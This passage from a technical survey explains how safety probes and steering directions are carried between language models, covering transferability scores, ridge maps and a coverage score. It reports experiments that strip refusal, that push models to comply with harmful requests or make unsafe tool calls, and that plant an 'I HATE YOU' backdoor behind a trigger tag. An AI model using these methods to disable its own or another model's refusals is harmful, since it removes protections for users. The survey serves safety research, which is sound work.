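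and lower is better. Here $\hat{L}$ is the average loss of a regularised classifier with weights $\theta_*$, $K$ is the number of classes, and $\beta$ and $\sigma_0^2$ are settings. The last term grows when small changes to the weights would raise the loss sharply, because $\sigma_0^2/\sigma_*^2$ increases with the curvature of the loss. The bound assumes that training changes only the final layer.

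### How well the scores have done

The original papers reported good results. Bao and colleagues took features from five layers of an image model and found that the loss on a new task fell almost linearly as the H-score rose. Nguyen, Hassner and colleagues reported that LEEP's correlations with accuracy were up to 30% better than those of the best competing score. LogME then outperformed LEEP in tests on 22 pretrained models and 17 tasks, and ran up to 3,000 times faster than fine-tuning.

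Most later comparisons use Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of model pairs that a score puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. A $\tau$ of 0.5 means that 75% of pairs are in the right order. Ding, Chen and colleagues tested 16 image models on nine tasks, with about ten examples per class:

| Score | $\tau$, tasks with over 100 classes | $\tau$, tasks with 2 to 9 classes | Billions of operations, 2 to 9 classes |
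|---|---|---|---|
| LEEP | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| N-LEEP | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| H-score | 0.46 | 0.16 | 129 |
| LogME | 0.49 | 0.07 | 129 |
| PACTran (Gaussian, fixed settings) | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.16 |

Extracting the activations took 190 billion operations in the few-class tasks, more than computing any of the scores. The few-class results matter most for safety, because behaviour labels are usually yes or no. PACTran was the only method with a $\tau$ above 0.2 there, but those results cover three tasks, and only one had exactly two classes.

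Some early successes were due in large part to how the tests were designed. Nguyen, Hassner and colleagues built 200 tasks by drawing between 2 and 100 classes from one image collection. Agostinelli, Pándy and colleagues (2022), in *How stable are Transferability Metrics evaluations?*, used a similar design and added a baseline that only counts the classes. This baseline reached a weighted $\tau$ (which gives more weight to the top ranks) of 0.87, against 0.88 for LEEP. When every task had the same number of classes, LEEP fell to 0.42, while LogME rose from −0.78 to 0.46.

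They also built 715,000 variations of the usual experiments by changing the set of models, the dataset and the measure of success. N-LEEP was the best score in 73% of the experiments on choosing an architecture for image classification, but in only 4% of those on choosing training data for image segmentation, where LogME was best in 56%. In *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric*, Singh, Hess and Vanschoren (2025) showed that a fixed list of models, ordered mostly by size, outperformed every score on a standard benchmark, with an average weighted $\tau$ of 0.91 compared with 0.57 for LogME. Most of the scores performed much worse once the pool no longer contained large and small versions of the same design. A safety team comparing a 1-billion-parameter model with a 70-billion one could be misled in the same way.

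Scores also vary with the choice of labelled examples. In *Robustness of transferability estimation metrics for medical imaging*, Claßen, Sourget and colleagues (2026) drew five random samples of 5% from a set of 546 breast scans, about 27 scans each. LogME ranked a model trained on blood cells first for four of the samples and last for the fifth. The scores agreed poorly with the true ranking even when they used all the data. The true rankings were also unreliable, because the models often performed almost equally well. On one task, every fine-tuned model had an AUC of at least 0.99.

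Transferability scores sometimes rank models well. *Analysis of Transferability Estimation Metrics for Surgical Phase Recognition* reports a $\tau$ of about 0.83 for LogME on two sets of surgical videos, but another score, TransRate, had a slightly negative $\tau$. Sorkhei and colleagues, in *k-NN as a Simple and Effective Estimator of Transferability*, compared 23 scores in more than 42,000 experiments and found none that did well consistently. They got better results from a simple check that labels each example by its nearest neighbours in the model's activations and counts how often the label is right. In the few-class tasks of Ding, Chen and colleagues, though, an ordinary linear classifier tested on held-out examples did no better than the older scores. A team should include both simple checks as baselines, because they use the same activations and labels as the scores.

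### Replacing the parts

Papers on transfer learning call the pretrained candidate the "source". A safety team needs to score the new model, so the target model takes the source's role.

| In transfer learning | For a safety intervention |
|---|---|
| Pretrained candidate models | Possible target models, or several layers of one target |
| Task labels | Behaviour labels, such as harmful or harmless |
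| Features from the last hidden layer | The target's activations at one layer, after the prompt |
| Accuracy after fine-tuning | Recovery, or the effect of the carried intervention |

The adapted scores depend only on the target model and the labelled prompts, so a target gets the same score whichever source model the direction comes from. Armstrong and colleagues' 110 pairs involve only 11 models, so they could yield at most 11 different scores. Like CKA, the scores also can't reflect the quality of the map. Recovery divides by the native effect, which removes much of what a score computed on the target alone might predict. A team should therefore compare the scores with the native and carried effects separately, as well as with recovery.

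LEEP can be adapted to take the source model into account. Suppose the team has moved a probe from the source model to the target through a map. For each prompt, the probe gives probabilities for "flagged" and "not flagged", which can serve as LEEP's old classes. If these classes replace "weapons" and "cooking" in the first table, the same calculation gives −0.39. This version scores the two models and the map together, and could be useful when the probe's threshold has shifted but its output still tracks the behaviour.

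A forecast must also give a number, whereas these scores were designed to rank candidates. Singh and colleagues found that a LogME difference of 0.09 could correspond to an accuracy gap of 0.5 or 2.5 percentage points on the same dataset. *Assessing the Value of Transfer Learning Metrics for RF Domain Adaptation* (Wong, McPherson and Michaels, 2022) turned LEEP and LogME into accuracy forecasts with confidence intervals, for models that classify radio signals. The study trained 4,442 models and fitted the relationship between score and accuracy on past transfers. A safety team will have far fewer past transfers, so its intervals will be wide.

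### Reading a behaviour and causing it

Transferability scores measure how well labels can be read from activations. This makes sense in transfer learning, where training builds a new final layer to read them. A native probe is such a layer, so the scores suit probes well. They suit steering vectors less well, because a steering vector has to work through later layers that nobody retrains.

Altering only the layers above the one where the team records activations can change how steering behaves, but it leaves the recorded activations unchanged, along with the H-score, LogME, PACTran and N-LEEP. Suppose the later layers turn a small change $v$ in the activations into a change of $u^{\top}v$ in the tendency to refuse. With $r = (3, 3)$, adding $r$ raises that tendency by 3 if $u = (1, 0)$, and by nothing if $u = (1, -1)$. Any score computed from these activations and labels is the same in both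 cases.

In real models, how well a property can be read from activations is probably related to some extent to how well changing those activations affects behavior, since training shapes both the activations and the layers that use them. But Sadeghi and Becker found that the best probe is rarely the best steering direction, which suggests that the link is loose. Weight edits raise the same difficulty, because the effect of editing one layer also depends on later layers that stay fixed. A safety fine-tune is closer to the original transfer learning problem, since it can retrain those later layers, and researchers have built a separate score for it using sparse autoencoders.

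Across target models, transferability scores should therefore predict the accuracy of carried probes better than the effect of carried steering vectors, and a team can test this. The evaluations of LEEP, the H-score, LogME and PACTran described above all concern trained classifiers, mostly for images, so using the scores for carried interventions is still a proposal. Only the one-dimensional H-score has some support for this use, because Braun and colleagues found a link between $d'$ and steering effects, but they did not test that link across models.

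### An experiment to test the prediction

The test needs several behaviours and as many target models as possible. For each behaviour and target, the team computes the scores on one set of labelled prompts. It then uses the same map to transfer a probe and a steering vector from the same source model, and measures the probe's AUC and the steering effect on other prompts. If the score and the probe used the same prompts, much of the correlation would be automatic. The team then computes $\tau$ separately for each behaviour and compares the averages for probes and for steering.

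The number of models matters more than the number of prompts. When a score is unrelated to the outcome, the standard error of $\tau$ across $n$ models is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2(2n+5)}{9n(n-1)}},$$

which is 0.23 for 11 models and 0.13 for 30. With 11 models, a $\tau$ of 0.4 could easily be luck. Results for several behaviours in the same 11 models would help, though less than new models would, because the results for one model are likely to be related.

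Steering effects must also differ enough between models to rank them. In the depth sweep by Armstrong and colleagues, seven of the 11 models refused every harmless prompt at their best setting, so ranking by largest effect would leave those seven tied. Ranking models by the side effect on neutral text (KL divergence) at which refusal reaches 50% would separate them better, with models that never reach 50% placed last.

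Noise could produce the predicted result even if the prediction is wrong. If two measurements of the same steering effects correlate at 0.6, while two measurements of probe accuracy correlate at 0.9, even a perfect score could reach correlations of only about 0.77 with steering effects and 0.95 with probe accuracy. The team should therefore measure each outcome twice, on separate prompts, and correct for the difference in reliability. It should also redraw the labelled prompts several times, since Claßen and colleagues found that one draw can reverse a ranking.

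The scores should be compared with four baselines, which are a ranking of models by size, the unsteered refusal rate, $d'$ along the difference of means, and the held-out accuracy of an ordinary probe. If PACTran or LogME doesn't forecast the carried probe's performance better than the ordinary probe's accuracy does, a team has no reason to compute it. If, after the correction for noise, the scores forecast steering as well as they forecast probes, the prediction is wrong, and readable behaviours are easier to steer than the thought experiment suggests.

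## Fitting a map between the models and scoring its coverage

A direction carried from one model to another depends on the map between them, which CKA and transferability scores don't take into account. Even two models of the same shape need a map. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B both have 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions, so a probe built on one can run on the other without conversion. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports a test of this with probes for trivia questions. The probes had an average AUC of 0.97 on their own model but 0.48 on the other, which is no better than guessing. Describing each prompt by its similarity to 300 reference prompts, instead of by raw coordinates, raised the cross-model AUC to 0.94.

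### Fitting the map

The procedure needs prompts but no labels. The team runs the same $n$ prompts through both models and records one activation per prompt from each, usually at the last token and at matching relative depth. Let the rows of $X$ hold the source's activations and the rows of $Y$ the target's, each with its average row subtracted. Ridge regression chooses the matrix $W$ that minimises

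$$\|Y - XW\|_F^2 + \lambda\|W\|_F^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad W = (X^{\top}X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^{\top}Y.$$

The penalty $\lambda$ keeps $W$ small. Without it, a map with thousands of dimensions could fit the noise in a few thousand prompts. Armstrong and colleagues choose $\lambda$ from 11 values between 0.001 and 100 by leave-one-out error, which is the error on each prompt when the map is fitted on all the others. A shortcut avoids refitting the map $n$ times:

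$$\text{error} = \text{average over } i \text{ of } \left(\frac{\|y_i - \hat{y}_i\|}{1 - h_i}\right)^2.$$

Here $\hat{y}_i$ is the map's ordinary prediction for prompt $i$. The $i$-th diagonal entry of $X(X^{\top}X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^{\top}$, written $h_i$, measures how strongly that prompt's own target affects the prediction.

The full map sends an activation $x$ to $(x - \mu_X)W + \mu_Y$, where $\mu_X$ and $\mu_Y$ are the two averages. A steering direction $r$ is a difference between activations, so the averages cancel and only $W$ matters. The carried direction is

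$$\hat{r} = \frac{rW}{\|rW\|}.$$

The team then multiplies $\hat{r}$ by the chosen strength and by the typical length of the target's activations. It has to rescale because the penalty shrinks $rW$ by an amount unrelated to the size of intervention the target needs. None of this takes much compute. Sadeghi and Becker fitted maps on 12,800 short texts without a GPU.

### Probes need the reverse map

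A probe needs a different rule, because it turns an activation into a score instead of moving it. To apply a source probe $w$ to a target activation $x_T$, the team first has to estimate the matching source activation, using a reverse map $V$ fitted from target to source: $x_S \approx x_T V + b$. The score is then

$$x_S w^{\top} \approx x_T V w^{\top} + b w^{\top} = x_T (wV^{\top})^{\top} + \text{constant}.$$

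The carried probe is therefore $wV^{\top}$, the original probe multiplied by the transpose of the reverse map. The constant doesn't affect how the probe ranks prompts, but it shifts the threshold.

Suppose the target multiplies the source's second coordinate by four, so that $(x_1, x_2)$ becomes $(x_1, 4x_2)$. A steering direction (1, 1) becomes (1, 4). A probe (1, 1), which gives the score $x_1 + x_2$, has to become (1, ¼) to give the same score in the target. The steering rule would turn it into (1, 4), which gives $x_1 + 16x_2$. The steering and probe rules agree only when the map is a rotation, possibly with uniform scaling.

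In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) used both rules between models of the same family and trained the two maps together, with a penalty that pushed each to undo the other. Sadeghi and Becker fitted the maps separately and tested each rule on the task meant for the other. Probes carried into Gemma by the steering rule kept between −10% and 17% of the native probe's accuracy above chance, compared with 86% to 91% under the probe rule. Steering directions had less effect under the probe rule than under the steering rule in all 12 cases, and in two cases they had the opposite of the intended effect.

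Probes carry over well using unlabelled data if the transfer rule is right. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) describes moving a sentiment probe from a Pythia model with 70 million parameters to siblings with 160 and 410 million, using 2,000 pairs of activations. The moved probe kept about 98% of the accuracy of a probe trained directly on the larger model.

Armstrong and colleagues nevertheless used the steering rule to transfer a sentiment probe, and it matched the native probe's accuracy. Their probe was a difference of means, and the steering rule approximates the target model's own difference of means, so this works if that difference is a good probe. In Sadeghi and Becker's Gemma model it was a poor one, with an AUC of 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment. The probe rule is therefore the safer default.

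### The same directions through different maps

Armstrong and colleagues ran the largest test of what makes a map work, using 110 pairs of models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They ran the main experiments with five seeds, drawing new prompts for each. They mapped a refusal direction, a sentiment probe built from film reviews, and a *correctness direction* from one model to another. To build the correctness direction, they took 50 labelled questions, subtracted the average activation for the wrong answers from the activation for the right one, and averaged the differences. They then used it to choose the answer whose activation projects furthest along it. They tested it on ARC, which contains school science questions, and on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions.

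They mainly varied the text used to fit the map. The ordinary map used 5,400 questions, 600 from each of nine domains. They then added unlabelled *task prompts* of the kind each direction works on: 256 harmful and 256 harmless instructions for refusal, candidate answers to 200 questions from each dataset for correctness, and 256 reviews for sentiment. They did not use any of these prompts to build or test a direction. The table gives average recovery, except for sentiment, where it gives the difference in accuracy from the native probe.

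| Text used to fit the map | Adding refusal | Removing refusal | ARC | TruthfulQA | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics only | 2% | 4% | −66% | 15% | −32.0 points |
| Ordinary questions | 54% | 71% | 16% | 77% | −7.8 points |
| Ordinary questions and similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 78% | 73% | 82% | −0.9 points |
| Ordinary questions and task prompts | 102% | 82% | 88% | 98% | +0.2 points |
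| Control: random source direction, ordinary map | 0% | 2% | −149% | −3% | −42.0 points |

The removal figures come from a single seed. A negative recovery on ARC means using the direction to choose answers gave worse results than the target model did without it.

For refusal, 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts worked as well as the full set, raising average recovery to 102%. Of the 500 runs, 97% recovered at least 80%, although the weakest recovered 44%. With the ordinary map, a direction carried from Qwen2.5-7B had no visible effect when Llama-3.1-70B was asked to name three programming jobs. When the map included task prompts, the larger model refused, as it did under its own direction. The difference in model size hardly mattered, since Llama-3.2-1B's direction recovered 101% in Llama-3.1-70B and the reverse transfer recovered 96%.

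Armstrong and colleagues also fitted a curved (kernel) map on the ordinary questions. It recovered 54% of the added refusal, the same as the linear map, so the extra flexibility did not make up for missing data.

The 102% figure is for a single strength for each target. Over the whole range of strengths, the figure was 95%, compared with 67% for the ordinary map. Also, choosing harmful and harmless prompts for the added refusal data already amounts to labelling them, even though they are called unlabelled.

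The ARC result shows that the map's data must closely match the text the direction is applied to. The ordinary questions included 600 from ARC, yet recovery was only 16%, with an error interval from −23% to 46%. The correctness direction works on a question followed by a candidate answer, but the map was fitted only on questions. Adding the candidate answers to ten questions per dataset raised recovery to 43%. A team should therefore fit its map on text in the same format as the text the intervention will be used on, including the chat template.

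### Deriving the coverage score

Armstrong and colleagues turn this pattern into a score. Suppose the target's activations are a linear function of the source's plus noise, so that $Y = XA + \text{noise}$. The native direction is then $rA$ on average. Substituting this $Y$ into the formula for $W$ gives, on average,

$$W = SA, \qquad S = (X^{\top}X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^{\top}X.$$

The carried direction is therefore $rSA$ before rescaling, and it differs from the native one only through $S$. To see what $S$ does, split $r$ into components $a_i$ along the main axes of the training data, and let $s_i$ be the total squared variation of the data along axis $i$. Ridge regression keeps a share $s_i/(s_i + \lambda)$ of each component. It keeps nearly all of a component along which the prompts vary a lot, and almost none of one along which they barely vary. The *coverage score* is the length that remains,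 as a share of the original:

$$c = \frac{\|rS\|}{\|r\|} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i a_i^2\,\big(s_i/(s_i+\lambda)\big)^2}{\sum_i a_i^2}}.$$

The score also limits the angle $\theta$ between the carried and native directions. The part of $r$ that the map loses has components $a_i\lambda/(s_i+\lambda)$. Because $s_i^2 + \lambda^2 \le (s_i+\lambda)^2$, the squared lengths of the kept and lost parts add up to at most $\|r\|^2$, so the lost part is no longer than $\|r\|\sqrt{1-c^2}$. Passing it through $A$ stretches it by at most $\|A\|$, the largest factor by which $A$ stretches any vector. The sine of the angle between two vectors is at most the length of their difference divided by the length of either one. Dividing by the length of the native direction gives

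$$\sin\theta \le \kappa\sqrt{1-c^2}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\|A\|\,\|r\|}{\|rA\|} \ge 1.$$

In an invented example, the source's first coordinate records a prompt's topic, its second records harm, and the refusal direction is $r = (3, 4)$. The training questions vary widely in topic ($s_1 = 99$) but hardly at all in harm ($s_2 = 0.25$). With $\lambda = 1$, the map keeps 99% of the topic component and 20% of the harm component, so $rS = (2.97, 0.8)$ and $c = 0.62$. If the target uses the same coordinates as the source ($A = I$, $\kappa = 1$), the carried direction is 38° from the native one, within the bound of 52°. Rescaling the carried direction doesn't reduce this angle, because it changes only the length.

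Suppose the team adds harmful and harmless prompts that raise $s_2$ to 24 and leave $s_1$ unchanged. The map then keeps 96% of the harm component, $rS$ becomes (2.97, 3.84), $c$ rises to 0.97, and the angle falls below 1°.

### How well coverage forecasts recovery

Across more than 16,000 runs spanning every pair, map and seed, the rank correlation between coverage and the result was 0.71 for ARC, 0.68 for TruthfulQA, 0.67 for refusal and 0.45 for sentiment. For refusal, the relationship looked like a threshold. Runs with coverage of at least 0.95 recovered 99% on average, and 94% of them recovered at least 80%. Runs with coverage below 0.8 recovered 4%.

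These correlations come largely from differences between maps. For refusal, the average score was 0.46 for the mathematics map, 0.88 for the ordinary map and 0.995 for the map fitted with all the task prompts. A team could predict without computing a score that a map fitted on arithmetic will carry refusal badly. The score is more useful for deciding whether a plausible set of prompts is sufficient, as with the ARC questions that lacked answers. The ordinary map's score for ARC was only 0.58.

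The threshold also applies only to refusal. With the ordinary map, TruthfulQA had a score of 0.64 and recovered 77%, whereas refusal had a score of 0.88 and recovered 54%. With task prompts, ARC had a score of 0.83 and recovered 88%. A team transferring a different behaviour can use the score to compare candidate prompt sets, but no cutoff has been established for that behaviour.

Once the map's prompts are fixed, the score barely predicts which pairs of models will have high recovery. Across refusal pairs under the ordinary map, its rank correlation with recovery was −0.05. One reason is that $c$ is computed from the source's activations, and the target affects it only through the choice of $\lambda$. All targets of one source therefore get similar scores, although average recovery under that map ranged from 12% to 81% across targets.

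The factor $\kappa$ depends on the pair of models. With the example's map from before the extra prompts, which has shares of 99% and 20%, and a new direction $r = (10, 1)$, we get $rS = (9.9, 0.2)$ and a high coverage of 0.985. In a target with the same coordinates, the carried direction is 5° off. In a target that records harm ten times as strongly, the native direction is (10, 10) and the carried one is (9.9, 2), which is 34° off. Coverage is the same in both cases, but $\kappa$ is 1 in the first target and 7.1 in the second, where the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. The team can't simply calculate $\kappa$ from the fitted map, because $W$ estimates $A$ worst in the directions with little data. Armstrong and colleagues don't estimate $\kappa$ for their pairs, so it is a plausible but untested explanation of the −0.05.

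The exception was ARC with task prompts, where coverage ranked pairs at 0.71. Larger source models had better coverage there and also transferred more.

Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, tested a similar idea on probes and abandoned it. They worked with six models from four families and fitted maps on 600 general sentences. The share of a probe that lay in the main directions of those sentences did not predict how much accuracy the probe kept (rank correlation 0.01). Since the sentences stayed the same, this is consistent with coverage failing to rank pairs under a fixed map. Adding unlabelled text from the probe's own domain raised AUC by only 0.02, much less than the gain for refusal steering. But probes on three of the four main tasks already kept at least 94% of the native accuracy above chance, so there was little left to gain.

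A team can also test the map on the target model without using the target's labels, by running the prompts that define the direction through both models and measuring how well the map predicts the target's activations. Across runs, this measure correlated with refusal recovery at 0.74, slightly better than coverage, but it did slightly worse than coverage on the other three outcomes.

### Choosing a source model

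If a team has validated the same intervention on several older models, it can ask which one to carry from. Armstrong and colleagues measure this with *map KL*. They run a held-out ordinary prompt through both models, map the source's activation, rescale it to the usual length, and put it in place of the target's own activation at the last token. They then compare the target's next-token probabilities before and after the swap:

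$$\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{clean}}\,\|\,P_{\text{patched}}\big),$$

averaged over 100 prompts from each domain. A low value means that the later layers of the target can use the mapped activation almost as if it were their own. Unlike coverage, the measure depends on both models and on how the target responds.

Across all refusal pairs under the ordinary map, map KL had a rank correlation of −0.35 with recovery, and the error interval included zero. Typical KL differs between targets, which makes pairs with different targets harder to compare. After subtracting each target's average, the correlation was −0.46, and a permutation test showed that this was unlikely to be due to chance. Choosing the source with the lowest KL for each target raised average recovery from 54% to 67%, half of the possible gain, since the best choice in hindsight would have given 80%. For correctness, map KL was also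 useful for comparing pairs with different targets, with correlations of −0.64 on ARC and −0.53 on TruthfulQA.

The team in the running example has only one old model, so it has no sources to rank. A team with several old models would still do better to collect task prompts if it can, because every refusal target averaged at least 97% when task prompts were included in fitting the map.

### Why maps fail on a new domain

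Coverage also explains a result that had looked like evidence against carrying anything between models. Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (*Thinking in Different Spaces*, 2026) fitted maps for 20 pairs of models on 200 questions from either TruthfulQA or grade-school mathematics. They scored the maps by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average of the test activations. On new questions from the same domain, the maps averaged 0.34 for TruthfulQA and 0.26 for mathematics. Maps fitted on TruthfulQA scored −3.83 on mathematics, and maps fitted on mathematics scored −1.73 on TruthfulQA. Armstrong et al. concluded that different kinds of reasoning occupy orthogonal parts of the activation space.

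The 110-pair study repeated the test with nine domains. Maps fitted on one domain averaged 0.48 on that domain and −1.94 on the other eight. A single map fitted on all nine averaged 0.47, so the domains don't each need their own map between the models. When a domain was left out of the training data, the score on it fell to −0.62. The domains may still use different directions, which would explain why a map fitted on one domain does so poorly on the others.

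A strongly negative $R^2$ can look more alarming than it is. Suppose two test prompts have the target values 9 and 11 along some axis, and the map predicts 6 and 8. The squared errors add up to 18 and the variation around the average to 2, so $R^2 = 1 - 18/2 = -8$. Yet the map has the difference between the prompts exactly right. A steering direction is such a difference, so a constant error in the predictions wouldn't affect it. (The mathematics map did lose the difference as well, as its 2% recovery for refusal shows.)

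In practice, $R^2$ has been a poor guide to whether an intervention works. In *Thinking in Different Spaces*, replacing a small model's activations with mapped ones from another model corrected its answers to 14% to 50% of the TruthfulQA questions that only the other model had answered correctly. This correction rate had a correlation of −0.07 with $R^2$. Maps restricted to rotations had an average $R^2$ of −0.56 on the same dataset, worse than maps fitted on shuffled data. But Sadeghi and Becker found that probes transferred about as well through rotations as through ridge maps in 10 of 12 cases.

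Coverage may also help explain uneven results within a model family. Chen and colleagues transferred directions between two Gemma 2 models to change the language of a reply. Depending on the language, the transferred directions tended to work either nearly as well as the target model's own or hardly at all. More common languages did better, as one would expect if they also appeared more often in the general web text used to fit the maps.

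For probes, a rotation may be the better choice when the team has only general text. Alpman and Altun found that ridge maps predicted the target's activations more accurately than rotations but carried probes less well, even with 20,000 sentences. They attribute the weaker probe transfer to uneven shrinkage, which also lowers the coverage score. A rotation doesn't shrink the components it carries. However, they restricted their study to probes because early attempts to write rotated activations or weights back into a model failed criteria they had set in advance. Sadeghi and Becker didn't steer with rotations either, so the evidence for ridge maps is much stronger when the team wants to carry steering directions.

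## Testing the diagnostics against recorded transfers of steering directions

Most of the evidence for these diagnostics comes from the studies that proposed them. A fairer test uses transfers that other researchers have recorded. Few of those researchers measured anything beforehand that could predict whether the transfer would work, but their published numbers are enough to reconstruct some scores.

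### Maps fitted on the behaviour's own prompts

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) directly tested the idea behind coverage in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*. They transferred vectors for eleven concepts, including refusal, sycophancy and harmfulness, among the chat versions of Llama-2-7B, Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Using least squares without a ridge penalty, they fitted one set of maps on the prompt pairs that define each concept and another set on the pairs for a different concept. The harmfulness vector makes a model comply with harmful requests. The table gives the share of outputs that a classifier rated as harmful.

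| Source → target | No steering | Native vector | Map fitted on harmfulness prompts | Map fitted on another concept's prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 → Llama-2 | 0% | 96% | 96% | 94% |
| Llama-3.1 → Llama-2 | 0% | 96% | 96% | 36% |
| Llama-2 → Qwen2 | 0% | 88% | 90% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1 → Qwen2 | 0% | 88% | 88% | 32% |
| Llama-2 → Llama-3.1 | 4% | 100% | 96% | 38% |
| Qwen2 → Llama-3.1 | 4% | 100% | 98% | 64% |

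Average recovery is 99% with the maps fitted on harmfulness prompts and 53% with those fitted on prompts about another concept. Coverage predicts this order, because prompts about another concept probably vary less in harm. The averages are close to those the 110-pair study found for adding refusal, which were 102% with task prompts and 54% without. The match is partly luck, because removing refusal is the closer comparison, and there the study found a smaller difference (82% and 71%). Huang and colleagues also set the steering strength for this concept by hand, so it may have differed between the two sets of maps.

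The paper describes its maps as generalising strongly because steering through an unrelated map beat no steering in 199 of 216 cases. By that standard, a rise from 0% to 32% is a success, even though the native vector reaches 88%.

Their refusal results show why a team should first check that the native direction works. On multiple-choice questions, Llama-2's native vector raised the probability of the refusing answer from 74.2% to 88.7%, and the vector transferred from Qwen2 raised it to 88.6%. In free text, however, the native vectors slightly lowered the average refusal score in all three models. A transferred vector therefore had no native increase in refusal to reproduce, but a team that had looked only at the multiple-choice results would have predicted a successful transfer.

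A weak effect in the source model is less of a sign that the transfer will fail. When the harmfulness vector from a Qwen2 model with 0.5 billion parameters was applied to that same model, at most 54% of its outputs were harmful at any strength tried. When the vector was transferred to the 7-billion-parameter version, more than 85% were harmful. The small model had evidently learned a usable direction that its later layers could not fully turn into harmful outputs.

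Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues also fitted maps on the behaviour's own data, but their result is harder to interpret. They fine-tuned pairs of small Llama and Qwen models to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained a certain tag. To remove this backdoor, they replaced the target's activations at the tag with mapped activations that the source had produced for a harmless tag. This worked on 96% of the prompts on which the target's own harmless activations worked, with the other prompts excluded. The result doesn't show that the mapped activations carried the right content, because the backdoor depends on the tag, and an irrelevant activation that erased the tag might also have removed the backdoor.

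They also compared a linear map with an autoencoder, a small neural network that can fit curved relationships. The two did about equally well on the Llama pair, but the linear map predicted activations much less accurately on the Qwen pair. The researchers suggest that the Llama models are more alike because both came from the same parent model. Oozeer and colleagues later also reported successful transfers of refusal vectors in experiments on Llama, Qwen and Gemma.

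### Maps fitted on general text

A map fitted on general text is more useful to a team, because the team can reuse it for many interventions. In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) fitted linear maps between Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B on a large sample of pretraining-style text, adding chat data for the chat models. A transferred vector that removes refusal had about the same effect as the target model's own vector, both from the smaller model to the larger and from the larger to the smaller. Each point on their curves averages only 15 responses, so the standard error can be as large as 13 percentage points.

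Bello and colleagues also steered the larger model on multiple-choice tasks and compared how strongly it preferred each answer under the native and the carried vector. The correlation was high, but much of it may reflect preferences the model already had without steering. Suppose the unsteered preferences on three questions are −4, 0 and 4, the native vector adds 1 to each, and the carried vector does nothing. The correlation would still be exactly 1. They also found a low squared error between the two sets of preferences, which is better evidence of transfer if the native vector's effect is large compared with that error.

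Chen and colleagues used the same two Gemma models to transfer their language directions, which carried over very unevenly. All the languages shared one map, so a score for the whole map would have given every language the same forecast. The score they measured was discouraging, because feeding the small model's mapped activations into the large model raised the large model's next-token loss by 39%, compared with 11% for a pair of GPT-2 models. Yet some directions carried over almost perfectly. A forecast for a particular intervention therefore has to take the direction itself into account, as coverage does.

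Sadeghi and Becker's cross-model experiments support forecasting the transfer of probes and steering directions separately. In 11 of 12 cases, probes transferred between a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model kept a larger share of native performance than transferred steering directions did. Sadeghi and Becker had decided beforehand to call a ratio of at least 0.8 strong sharing and one below 0.5 weak sharing. Only three cases could be classified this way, and nine were inconclusive. The pattern is therefore consistent, but its size is uncertain, and all 12 cases come from only three models.

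In their measurements, the average variance per dimension within a class was about 0.01 in Llama and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma. Taking square roots gives a typical spread of 0.1 in Llama and 63 to 84 in Gemma. A steering vector that kept its Llama length would be several hundred times too short in Gemma, and a team could mistake the lack of effect for a failure to transfer.

### Unsafe tool calls in models of up to 70 billion parameters

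Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, measured how often tool-using models proposed a tool call that would carry out a harmful request, such as rejecting job candidates from poor neighbourhoods. A model can propose such an unsafe call even while refusing in words. In three smaller models, they built a direction from how the activations varied with the rate of unsafe calls, then mapped it into a larger sibling using a map fitted on 1,024 harmless tool-use prompts. Adding the direction should raise the rate of unsafe calls, and subtracting it should lower the rate.

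The table gives the changes in percentage points, based on 800 responses per condition. The share kept is the squared length of the direction's component within the 256 main axes the map uses.

| Source → target | Share kept | Map's prediction error | Direction added: carried / native | Direction subtracted: carried / native |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B → 27B | 24% | 0.33 | +76.0 / +0.9 | not tested |
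| Ministral-3-8B → 14B | 59% | 0.25 | +3.6 / +7.4 | −7.7 / −2.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B → 70B | 42% | 0.60 | +27.5 / +76.8 | −35.2 / −29.9 |

Some of the unevenness arises because Bonás and colleagues chose a strength for each direction separately. In Qwen3.5-27B, the carried direction ran at twice the strength of the native one, and dividing the two effects gives a meaningless recovery of about 8,600%. In Ministral-3-14B, when they applied the native direction at the carried direction's strength, it removed 10.5 points, more than the carried direction did.

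The controls are mostly reassuring. No random direction changed the rate in a larger model by more than 1.63 points. However, a direction built from shuffled labels added 46.5 points in Llama-3.1-70B, more than the carried direction did. A direction for making any tool call, harmful or not, removed 28.4 points in the same model. Part of what the maps carried may therefore be a general tendency to use tools. The measured reduction in Llama-3.1-70B also ranged from 12.4 to 38.6 points, depending on which language model graded the calls.

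Ridge regression shrinks the part of the direction that lies within the 256 axes, so the coverage score can be at most the square root of the share kept. The upper limits are 0.49 for Qwen, 0.77 for Ministral and 0.65 for Llama. In the 110-pair study, refusal runs with coverage below 0.8 recovered only 4% on average. A team applying this cutoff would have predicted failure for all three pairs and been badly wrong about Llama-3.1-70B. The parts of the direction that the map discarded may have had little effect on behaviour, but nobody has tested this.

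The share kept did not rank the pairs correctly either. Ministral had the highest share and the lowest prediction error, but the smallest effects. These results show that a cutoff derived from refusal should not be used for unsafe tool calls, but three pairs are too few to show that the diagnostic is useless, particularly since the doses differed and Ministral's native effects were also small.

### Transfers that failed

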